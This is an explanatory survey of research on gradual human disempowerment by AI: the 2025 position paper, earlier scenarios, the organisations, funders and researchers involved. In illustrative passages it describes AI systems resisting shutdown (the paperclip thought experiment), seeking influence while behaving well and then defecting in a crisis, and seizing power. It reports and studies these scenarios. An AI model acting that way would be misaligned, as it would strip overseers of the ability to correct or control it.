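# Research organisations working on the gradual loss of human control to AI

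## What is the gradual erosion of human control?

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in their roles step by step. It can happen without anyone intending it and without any AI system rebelling. For example, a bank might hand its lending decisions to software because its rivals have done so, a ministry might let an AI adviser draft its rules, and a newspaper might fill its pages with machine-written text. Each choice makes sense to the people making it. Some researchers think that, together, such choices could leave people with no real say over their economies, governments and cultures, and no way to regain it.

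The idea belongs to a wider debate about loss of control, which means any outcome in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, or the institutions that depend on them. Lawmakers and safety institutes have no agreed definition of the term, but they now routinely list it among their concerns. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on how to assess the risk. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report states that a risk of losing control remains, and it classes threats to human autonomy and effects on jobs as systemic risks. The expectation of a slow process also extends beyond people who study gradual disempowerment. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, considers a gradual loss more likely than an instantaneous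 one.

### Three routes to losing control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways AI might disempower humanity but examines only AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, usually quickly and against human wishes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) retells the usual illustration of takeover, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paperclips. The system stops people from switching it off, because it could then make no paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including human bodies.

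Power concentration requires a small group of people who use AI to gain extreme and lasting power over everyone else. Today, for example, a president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of soldiers and police officers to obey, and some might refuse. If AI systems ran the weapons and surveillance, the president might need only the cooperation of the few people who control those systems.

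In gradual disempowerment, humans lose control without anyone seizing power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has all its legal powers but has learned not to use them.

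These routes can overlap. Companies and governments that adopt AI early may gain a lot of power before they lose control of it, so the first years of a gradual handover could look like power concentration. The distinction still affects which research would help. Much technical safety work aims to make AI systems follow their designers' intentions, which bears directly on takeover, but humans could lose control gradually even if the systems follow their instructions throughout.

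### The six claims

The concept got its name and its fullest statement in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that even incremental progress in AI could end in catastrophe. A peer-reviewed version followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, under a blunter title: *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It is a position paper, so it defends a view and reports no experiment. Its authors use the word "alignment" broadly, for how far any system does what people want, whether that system is a chatbot or an economy. Their argument has six claims:

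1. Economies, states and cultures are societal systems: large structures which people shape and which shape people's lives. At present they serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought to function at all.
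3. As the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it elsewhere. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings more economic power.
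6. If several systems drift far enough together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they might be unable even to sustain themselves. The authors call this an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is the familiar kind, such as elections, boycotts, strikes and public debate. Implicit alignment is the tendency of societal systems to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A company pays wages because it needs staff, and the staff spend them on what they like, so production follows their tastes without anyone planning it. Even a dictator needs officials and guards to cooperate. An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit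 alignment may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

The paper cites US data, accessed in December 2024, showing that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and that pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. These figures support the first two claims: the American economy still consists largely of people making things for other people. They do not show that human influence has begun to fall. If anything, the steady labour share is reassuring, since it held through a century of mechanisation and the arrival of the computer.

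The argument therefore depends on AI being different in kind from earlier machines. It draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that past technologies automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. If an AI system could do both, people would have no obvious work to move into.

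Several things would have to change before the conclusion followed. AI would have to replace people across nearly all cognitive work, rather than help them with it as it often does today. Firms would have to adopt it on that scale. The paper predicts that they would, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to faster competitors, and because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Households would also have to lose wage income without gaining an equally secure income from elsewhere. That depends on politics as well as technology, because governments could redistribute the proceeds and people could own shares in the companies that earn them. Rising wages would not refute the argument, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow during the early phase of automation and collapse before it is complete.

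### A state that stops living on its citizens' work

A state that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has selfish reasons to look after its citizens. Healthy, educated people earn more and so pay more tax, and the state relies on most of them to pay without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for such resources.

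Suppose that AI systems then take over most paid work. Tax revenue from wages shrinks, but revenue from AI companies' profits grows faster, so the state ends up richer while its citizens lose bargaining power. For example, suppose the state at first collects 80 in taxes on wages and 20 in taxes on profits. A wave of strikes that cuts wage taxes by a tenth costs it 8% of its revenue. If it later collects 10 from wages and 190 from profits, losing a tenth of wage taxes costs it only 0.5%.

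People still vote under the same constitutions, but a finance minister with money for either a university or a data centre no longer has a fiscal reason to choose the university. Citizens who once funded the government now live on its payments, which it could threaten to withhold. The government also loses less by restricting civil liberties. The older safeguards of last resort weaken too if the state automates its police and army, because it no longer relies on people who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience, and good enough surveillance can stop a protest before people gather.

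Rentier states are a partial precedent. Political scientists use the term for states that live on income such as oil revenue and tax their people little. Such states can grow more independent of their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. However, they still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens in one way but still needs them in others. No state has yet stopped depending on its citizens entirely, so the argument about that case has to rely on reasoning and analogy.

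### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

In the relative version of the economic story, the labour share of GDP falls towards zero while people live comfortably on dividends, redistribution or a basic income. The economy grows rapidly, but more and more of its activity consists of AI systems building and running things for purposes that have little to do with people. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food might be unaffordable even if entertainment is almost free.

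The paper compares the relative loss of control over culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In the absolute case, people can no longer understand the culture they live in, or they become material for ideological battles between AI systems. In the relative case, a state might have little crime and excellent services, but laws so complex that citizens could neither follow nor contest them. In the absolute case, the state would treat human involvement as a security risk.

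Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since many of the statistics that governments watch would be improving. Whether it would be a disaster is debatable. "Gradual Disempowerment" counts it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen goals. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions might look like a utopia, with contented people under benevolent AI management, but it fears an unintended handover that few people would have endorsed.

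### Why the usual checks might fail together

Societies can correct a system that goes wrong. States regulate markets, voters dismiss governments, and public opinion can shame a company into behaving better. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these corrections would be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human control to AI.

They point out that systems can influence each other in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company with far more money, and with AI systems to find the weak points in a legislature, could do the same more effectively.

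Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. If wages collapse and the state redistributes the profits of AI, people avoid poverty, but their welfare then depends entirely on the goodwill of a state that needs them less than before. Similarly, giving the state power over AI-made media to protect people from manipulation also gives the government control over what its voters know. Giving voters more power over the state instead leaves the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

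Finally, incentives in the economy, the state and culture all push towards less human control at the same time, even if no person or machine plans it. AI companies profit from weak regulation, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and some people with AI companions want the stigma around such relationships to fade.

The authors argue that these checks could fail together, but the historical cases do not prove that they would. Tobacco companies eventually lost many of their battles over regulation, but they lost to people who could vote, sue and stop buying cigarettes. The authors worry that AI would leave such actions with little effect. They suggest countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI-generated revenue, but expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping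 the process.

### Earlier statements of the idea

Much of this had already appeared in earlier work. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure in two parts, rather than a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A police force can then lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company can raise profits by manipulating customers. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over society's direction. In the second part, training also produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well while doing so benefits them, then stop cooperating during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. *What failure looks like* also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing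 happens.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how failure could happen slowly and how that slow failure was linked to takeover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said the changes would become irreversible because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI system, and would not want to undo them. He started from a narrower premise than the 2025 paper, describing what happens if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors think that building such systems would not be enough to keep humans in control.

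Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is responsible, whether those people are a unified group and whether they intend harm. The first of their six types is harm for which no one in particular is accountable. They cite the real "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

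In Critch and Russell's fictional "production web", companies automate their management and then nearly all their other jobs, because companies that don't automate cannot match their competitors' prices. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing find it quickest to trade with each other, until together they can operate without any human input. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, humanity depends on these companies for its basic needs, while they are using up its farmland and drinking water. Critch and Russell added this closed loop, an economy that needs people neither as workers nor as customers and so has no commercial reason to keep them alive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that their scheme does not classify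 catastrophes by whether people help to cause them, or by how many do.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, contrasts "decisive" risks such as the paperclip machine with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure household devices have left the world fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. She connects the everyday harms that AI ethicists study with existential risks, which are usually studied separately. Unlike gradual disempowerment, her scenario needs a trigger and ends in breakdown; in the 2025 paper, the economy may keep growing throughout.

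Bales asks what "disempowerment" means and distinguishes three forms. Domination is when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is when people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement is when humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. These forms need not occur together. For example, people might keep most of the Earth and live well on it while AI systems controlled the rest of the galaxy. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the arguments for expecting such systems remain speculative. This conclusion concerns takeover, where AI systems actively seek power. He leaves open how likely people are to lose their influence without any such attempt.

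## How many groups work on it, and who pays them?

Few organisations work on gradual disempowerment, and those that do also work on other things. Two published lists include seven organisations between them, and only the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the work on the 2025 paper, is on both. 80,000 Hours' list of places to do relevant research also includes Forethought and Rethink Priorities, both research non-profits, and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) also includes the AI Objectives Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future.

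### Why the lists differ

80,000 Hours lists possible employers because it gives career advice. Someone who wants to influence this research might do well at a grant-maker, even one that has published nothing on the subject. Jason Collins looked for groups "working on (or at least noting)" the risk, so a warning on a website was enough to qualify. He includes the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future because both warn of "human enfeeblement", in which people depend on AI for so much that they give up control. Neither passage he quotes uses the term "gradual disempowerment".

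Collins also considers who wrote the 2025 paper. One of its two lead authors and another co-author work at ACS. The AI Objectives Institute employs a co-author and has a stream of work on gradual disempowerment. On published evidence, it has a stronger case for inclusion on the 80,000 Hours list than Rethink Priorities does.

Both lists are provisional. 80,000 Hours labels its guide "exploratory", and Collins, who compiled his list after taking a course on AI strategy, writes that it reflects his own worldview. Both also leave out Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although Collins recommends a study it published in 2026 on how conversations with Claude can undermine users' autonomy. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on that study. Lists of organisations can easily miss such work because the researchers collaborate across institutions and often publish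 on several subjects.

Rethink Priorities appears to have published no study devoted to gradual disempowerment as of October 2026. The closest work is a report by Michael Dickens on how to make advanced AI go well, which he says represents his own beliefs, not those of Rethink Priorities. He concentrates on advocacy to reduce existential risk from AI and on how AI might affect animals. He chose policy advocacy over technical research mainly because he thinks advocacy gets much less attention.

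Rethink Priorities has an AI strategy team and a team that studies broader questions of worldview, and either could take up the subject. It also receives grants on behalf of other organisations, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The 80,000 Hours recommendation is therefore best read as a suggestion of where someone could do this research, not as evidence that Rethink Priorities already does it.

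### How many people?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people working on gradual disempowerment alone. The nearest estimates cover power concentration and a set of overlapping technical research agendas.

In *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for 80,000 Hours updated in December 2025, Hadshar (2025) knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time. Her estimate excludes the many officials, lawyers and academics who work against more ordinary concentrations of power. Some of the people she counts may also study gradual disempowerment, since the automation of human work contributes to both risks. But testing AI models for secret loyalty to a company's chief executive, for example, addresses power concentration and not necessarily gradual disempowerment.

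The consultancy Arb Research estimates the size of many other parts of the field in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorts work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025 into research agendas and gives most of them a number of full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one. Gradual disempowerment has no agenda of its own. The review instead spreads the relevant papers and organisations across several:

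- **"Aligned to who?"** covers ways to take account of many people's values when building AI. The 2025 paper appears here, and so does the AI Objectives Institute. The estimate is 5 to 15 full-time equivalents.
- **"Aligning what?"** treats institutions, markets and cultures as things that people may need to align, as well as individual AI systems. It includes ACS and the AI Objectives Institute, with an estimate of 5 to 10.
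- **"Theory for aligning multiple AIs"** covers the behaviour of many AI systems interacting with each other. ACS and the AI Objectives Institute appear again, with an estimate of 10.

These estimates add up to 20 to 35, but that total is a poor estimate of how many people work on gradual disempowerment. It counts some people more than once and includes many who work on other subjects. The first agenda, for example, includes research on whether chatbots can be politically neutral. The total also leaves out relevant work elsewhere. The paper *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment* is listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, in an agenda with 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

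The review also leaves out policy, strategy and indirect risks, which include much of the economics and political science of gradual disempowerment. Each entry is based on only about two hours of work and on public information alone. In the comments, someone involved in work by the company AE Studio reported that the entry on it listed three titles that did not match any real papers. The estimates are still useful as rough comparisons. Arb Research puts more than 500 full-time equivalents on improving models by adjusting their outputs and over 100 on testing what models can do, so even 35 people would be a small group by comparison.

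### The organisations compared

The table covers organisations that study gradual disempowerment, warn of something similar or work on a related risk. None of them appears to make gradual disempowerment its main subject. The last column gives the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for each organisation in 2025, including money that depended on donations from others. A dash means the fund's published recommendations do not list the organisation under its own name.

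| Organisation | Kind of body | Place of gradual disempowerment in its work | Fund's 2025 recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | Research group | One programme | $706,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Research non-profit | One programme | — |
| Forethought | Research non-profit | One subject among several | $103,000 |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | One published study | — |
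| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Warns of "human enfeeblement" | $289,000 |
| Secure AI Future | AI safety organisation | Warns of "human enfeeblement" | — |
| Rethink Priorities | Research non-profit | No dedicated study known | $194,000 for two teams |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research and advocacy non-profit | Related risk: AI takeover | $1,607,000 |
| METR | Non-profit that tests AI models | Related risk: dangerous AI capabilities | $548,000 |
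| Apollo Research | Organisation that tests AI models | Related risk: AI systems that scheme against people | — |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Related risk: loss of control | — |
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker | Possible employer for relevant research | — |

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The clearest public figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the share for AI at about 86%, or roughly $29 million.

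Twelve evaluators took part, including Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who wrote about accumulative risk. For each applicant, an evaluator estimated how much good each further dollar would do. For example, an evaluator might value a research group's first $100,000 highly because it would keep a scientist employed, but see less use for the next $100,000. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator's judgement. Software then combined the estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

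The $706,000 recommended for ACS was about 2% of the total, and $306,000 of it was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. MIRI's recommendation was larger, at $1,607,000, but $1,392,000 of that was a matching pledge. Groups may therefore receive less than the amounts in the table, and the fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

Almost all of the ACS money, $689,000, came from evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track. In its 2026 call, the fund describes the track as a search for ways to avoid "concentrations of authority" and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. This fits ACS's work on gradual disempowerment, but the evaluators may have funded ACS for other reasons, because the money was for general support and the fund reports that evaluators in 2025 often backed applications outside their tracks.

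According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Forethought would have received $80,000 more if Tallinn had given an extra $5 million in the round, and $170,000 more if he had given an extra $15 million. The fund published these figures to help other donors find organisations that could use their money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, with $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, and planned to announce the main recommendations in September. It also added a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The organisers argue that AI could replace humanity entirely, and that technology to improve human abilities, especially intelligence, could help people keep pace with AI in the economy. The round addresses the same worry as the 2025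 paper, but most proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment would limit AI's influence or strengthen democratic institutions rather than make people more competitive.

### Coefficient Giving and other private funders

Coefficient Giving has much more to spend on AI safety in general. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a call for proposals that the funder issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, with $40 million available across 21 areas of technical research. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant round for AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme, but she adds that more money is available privately.

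It is harder to tell how much Coefficient Giving spends on gradual disempowerment. The *Shallow review* lists it as a funder of several technical agendas, including detecting lies by AI models and building tools for aligning many AI systems, but not of "Aligned to who?" or "Aligning what?", the agendas closest to the subject. This doesn't rule out grants to people in those areas, because the review lists funders by agenda and gives no amounts for individual grants.

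Coefficient Giving also pays some of the people who describe the field. It is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends it as an employer and discloses the connection in a footnote. According to Arb Research, it also paid for the *Shallow review*. There is no sign that the money influenced either publication, but a reader who uses both to find out who funds research is relying on two sources with the same donor. Collins's list is a useful comparison partly because he wrote it on his own blog, although it is much less systematic than the review.

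The *Shallow review* lists the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, as a funder of both "Aligned to who?" and "Aligning what?". The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Google DeepMind also fund "Aligned to who?". The technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear funds "Aligning what?" and is also listed among its researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term prospects, is listed under other agendas, such as measuring progress towards AGI. The review doesn't give the amounts.

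In 2025, Tallinn's fund recommended three of the four organisations that 80,000 Hours recommends, and the fourth is Coefficient Giving. This leaves a small field vulnerable if a few donors change their minds. Matching pledges are meant to reduce that dependence by rewarding organisations that find other supporters, but they also make an organisation's income less certain while it looks for them.

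### Governments and AI companies

Governments and AI companies put larger sums into the narrower problem of AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its budget had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

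The institute describes alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. Such research addresses only part of the problem, because gradual disempowerment could happen even with obedient AI systems.

AI companies also fund research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Work on any of these could help prevent serious harm, but none concerns the loss of people's bargaining power over companies and states.

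That gap may reflect both what funders want and how hard the research is to specify. A laboratory can propose a monitor for AI agents, test it and report how often it works. It is less obvious what a year's work on gradual disempowerment should produce, and 80,000 Hours thinks the most useful next step is probably more research to understand the problem. AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer work that makes their products safer to sell over work that questions how much of the economy should rely on them. We cannot tell from the grant announcements alone which explanation matters more.

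### Courses, fellowships and jobs

Most newcomers would reach the subject through general training in AI safety. Neither list includes a course specifically on gradual disempowerment from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses. But Collins became interested in the subject through weekly discussions on BlueDot's AGI Strategy Course, and BlueDot published *Gradual disempowerment summary* (Chakravorty and Erwan, 2025), its own introduction to the 2025 paper. A short course can therefore introduce the idea, but would not by itself prepare someone to do original research on it.

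Fellowships offer more time and closer supervision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants in 2025 to three programmes that help people begin research:

- MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety, received a recommendation of $289,000.
- PIBBSS, which draws on the study of intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, received one of $1,014,000, although $994,000 of it was a matching pledge.
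- AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on research projects, received one of $200,000, of which $110,000 was a matching pledge.

All three recommendations were for general support, so it isn't clear from them how many participants study gradual disempowerment or whether any programme reserves places for it. PIBBSS's approach seems especially relevant, because the 2025 paper treats economies, states and cultures as systems with behaviour of their own. An applicant would still need to find a mentor who works on the subject.

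80,000 Hours recommends backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science, as well as machine learning. It suggests looking for work in universities, think tanks and research non-profits, or starting a career in AI governance while learning about the problem. The neighbouring field of power concentration also has few dedicated jobs. Hadshar advises most people to keep power concentration in mind in whatever work they already do, partly because badly planned efforts could give ideas to people who want power. But she thinks working on it directly is likely to be the best option for those who are well placed to do so.

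## What do the researchers who named gradual disempowerment work on now?

Six people wrote the 2025 paper, and they listed seven affiliations between them, from a university in Prague to a forecasting website. The only affiliation two of them shared was the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), listed by Jan Kulveit and Nora Ammann. Several had known each other's work for years. When Kulveit and his colleagues announced ACS in 2022, they thanked Ammann for her comments and named David Krueger's earlier research with Andrew Critch as one of the closest approaches to their own.

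The researchers have kept working together in smaller groups. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the study of Claude conversations. Krueger and Deger Turan both contributed to a 2025 research agenda on the social side of AI safety.

| Author | Affiliation in January 2025 | Later role or work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | ACS, Charles University | Principal investigator at ACS |
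| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research | List of research projects; study of Claude conversations |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder; ACS | Contributor to Charles University's AI research |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute; Metaculus, a forecasting website | Research agenda with Krueger and others |
| David Krueger | Mila, an AI institute, and the University of Montreal | Campaigning on AI risk |
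| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | Still a professor there in August 2025; study of Claude conversations |

Telic Research appears on the paper only as Douglas's affiliation and seems to have published little under its own name, so his writing is a better guide to what he has done since.

### The Prague group

Kulveit is a physicist who used to work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's profile, *Jan Kulveit*. He founded ACS with Tomáš Gavenčiak at the Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute at Charles University with experts in fields from statistical physics to cultural anthropology. Support from a non-profit as well as the university gives the group more flexibility and lets it offer competitive pay. The centre's undated page, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, names six researchers, including Ammann.

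ACS's founding statement starts from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. One lies between an AI system and its developers, and another between the developers' company and its government. Most researchers study one boundary and assume that other people can deal with the rest separately. ACS bets that problems at different boundaries affect each other. For example, a very persuasive AI system could change a country's politics, and the new government could then change what the developers were free to build.

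The group's most ambitious project is a theory of agents that contain other agents. An agent is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. A firm is an agent in this sense, and so are its employees, and a state contains many firms. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms competing on price. Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that nobody has equally good mathematics for the relationship between a firm and its employees.

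Kulveit wants to describe the firm and the employee with the same kind of mathematical object, while allowing them to believe different things and have goals for each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Ideally, the theory could also express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. He sees a possible starting point in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs. He had no finished theory, and after several failed attempts at an introduction, he published his explanation as a conversation with Claude.

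One reader responded with a very simple model in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose a move. Each person's choice can be intentional, because each might believe that the other is trying to guess their move. The pair's choice is not intentional, because no shared goal would make a random result better than every fixed one. If both choose fixed moves, the pair's choice also counts as intentional. The model therefore gives a precise sense in which purposeful people can form a group with no purpose of its own. It leaves out how a group changes what its members want, which a theory of firms or states would also need to explain.

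Other researchers are working on similar theories. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists a "scale-free" theory by Richard Ngo, who prefers to speak of coalitions rather than layers. He points out that a theory with layers might describe each layer differently, whereas a coalition is usually made up of smaller coalitions, as a group of countries is made up of countries, which are made up of provinces.

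### Why align a civilisation?

A pension fund's trustees might hand its investments to an AI system and ask for the best safe return. The system follows their instructions and buys shares in companies that are replacing their staff, including many of the fund's own members. Those companies also use obedient AI systems, and they spend some of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and on advertising that presents the job losses as inevitable. The members end up with less income and less political influence, even though every AI system followed its instructions and an engineer inspecting them one at a time would find nothing to repair.

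This is why ACS treats civilisation as the thing to align. Douglas adds that aligning institutions with people is only half the task. A healthy democracy needs a constitution and courts, but also citizens who want to keep them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the founding statement got the priorities badly wrong. He considered the boundary between developers and a single powerful AI system far harder and more lethal than any other, and thought skill in politics or in running a laboratory did nothing to solve it. He suspected people were moving to easier problems because nobody had a plan for the technical one.

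Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed about how sudden AI progress would be. If one system quickly overtakes everyone else, its goals decide the outcome. Kulveit expects more continuous progress, in which the most powerful system stays weaker than the rest of the world combined and AI transforms politics well before the most dangerous systems exist. Another commenter, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, denied that this was the real disagreement. The question still matters for gradual disempowerment, because a sudden takeover would leave little time for a slow handover.

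### What ACS has published since 2025

Much of the group's recent work concerns the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2025, Kulveit (2025) announced a study in *PNAS* in which language models chose between consumer products, academic papers and films. Either a person or a language model had summarised each option, and the models consistently preferred the options that language models had summarised. Kulveit calls this "AI-AI bias".

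If companies let such models choose their suppliers, a small business that wrote its own sales material could lose orders to one that used AI. This would be a small, measurable version of the process described in the 2025 paper. The models may also prefer machine-written summaries because those summaries are better, so it matters how much human readers share the preference.

Kulveit and Gavenčiak also contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues. In October 2025, ACS advertised three kinds of research post, with one- to two-year contracts and pay of $80,000 to $300,000. One was a gradual disempowerment fellowship for people who could work on economic models, theory or history. The other two were for research on the psychology and social behaviour of AI models, including how ideologies spread between them. In the job announcement,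 Kulveit warned applicants that some of the group's topics lack good feedback loops, so a researcher could spend a long time on them without finding out whether the work is right.

### Douglas's list of projects

A few months after the paper appeared, Douglas published a list of research projects for anyone to take up. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans. He had received seven when he last updated the offer.

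Several projects would test assumptions in the 2025 paper. It mostly considers the gradual loss of control alone and holds other dangers fixed, but AI systems might rebel or generals might attempt a coup while that loss was under way. Douglas wants policies compared across scenarios that combine these dangers. He guesses, for example, that putting all advanced AI development in a single national laboratory would reduce racing between companies and so lower the risk of misaligned AI. It might also make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state. Nobody appears to have done the full exercise, which would vary the speed and strength of each danger to see which policies still worked.

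The stability of property rights matters just as much, because shares and land are the obvious source of income for people who no longer earn wages. Many attempts to model the future economy assume that owners keep what they own. Douglas expects ownership to weaken by default, and wants historical studies and formal models of when it does. A good model might show how long an AI-run company would keep paying dividends to shareholders who could neither understand its business nor threaten it. Ben Millidge took up the question in a 2025 essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, and a formal model would show which assumptions its conclusion needs.

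Douglas suggests studying the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms as historical parallels. A study would trace who gained influence from the technology, who lost influence and by what steps. It would be most useful if it found people who saw the change coming and kept their influence. So far the researchers have offered brief comparisons, such as rentier states and the English aristocracy, and no full study seems to have followed from the list.

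Research on simulated societies is closer to producing results. Researchers can already run experiments in which hundreds of AI agents interact, and Douglas thought some of this work was interesting. He would like to know how ideas spread through such a population, and whether its members can escape a stable arrangement that is bad for all of them. The *PNAS* study is only a partial step, because its models made separate choices and did not form a society. ACS has advertised for someone to study how ideologies spread between AI systems, which suggests that the group wants to go further.

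Douglas also wants AI that complements people. A practical result would be a benchmark that scored a person and an AI working together, so that companies competed to build good partners for people as well as good replacements. Research on how well human-AI teams perform predates the list, but no such benchmark has become a standard target for developers. One obstacle is the expense, since every trial needs human participants. Another is that training a system to convince users it did what they wanted may be easier than training it to ask good questions.

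When Douglas wrote the list, his main focus was describing good futures. Such a description would have to explain how people could keep their influence when nobody needed their work, and why that arrangement would last. It would also have to deal with awkward details, such as how far AI systems should overrule people for their own good. The researchers have not published a description that meets this standard. Douglas thinks researchers should consider whether the best future is one in which nobody ever builds AGI.

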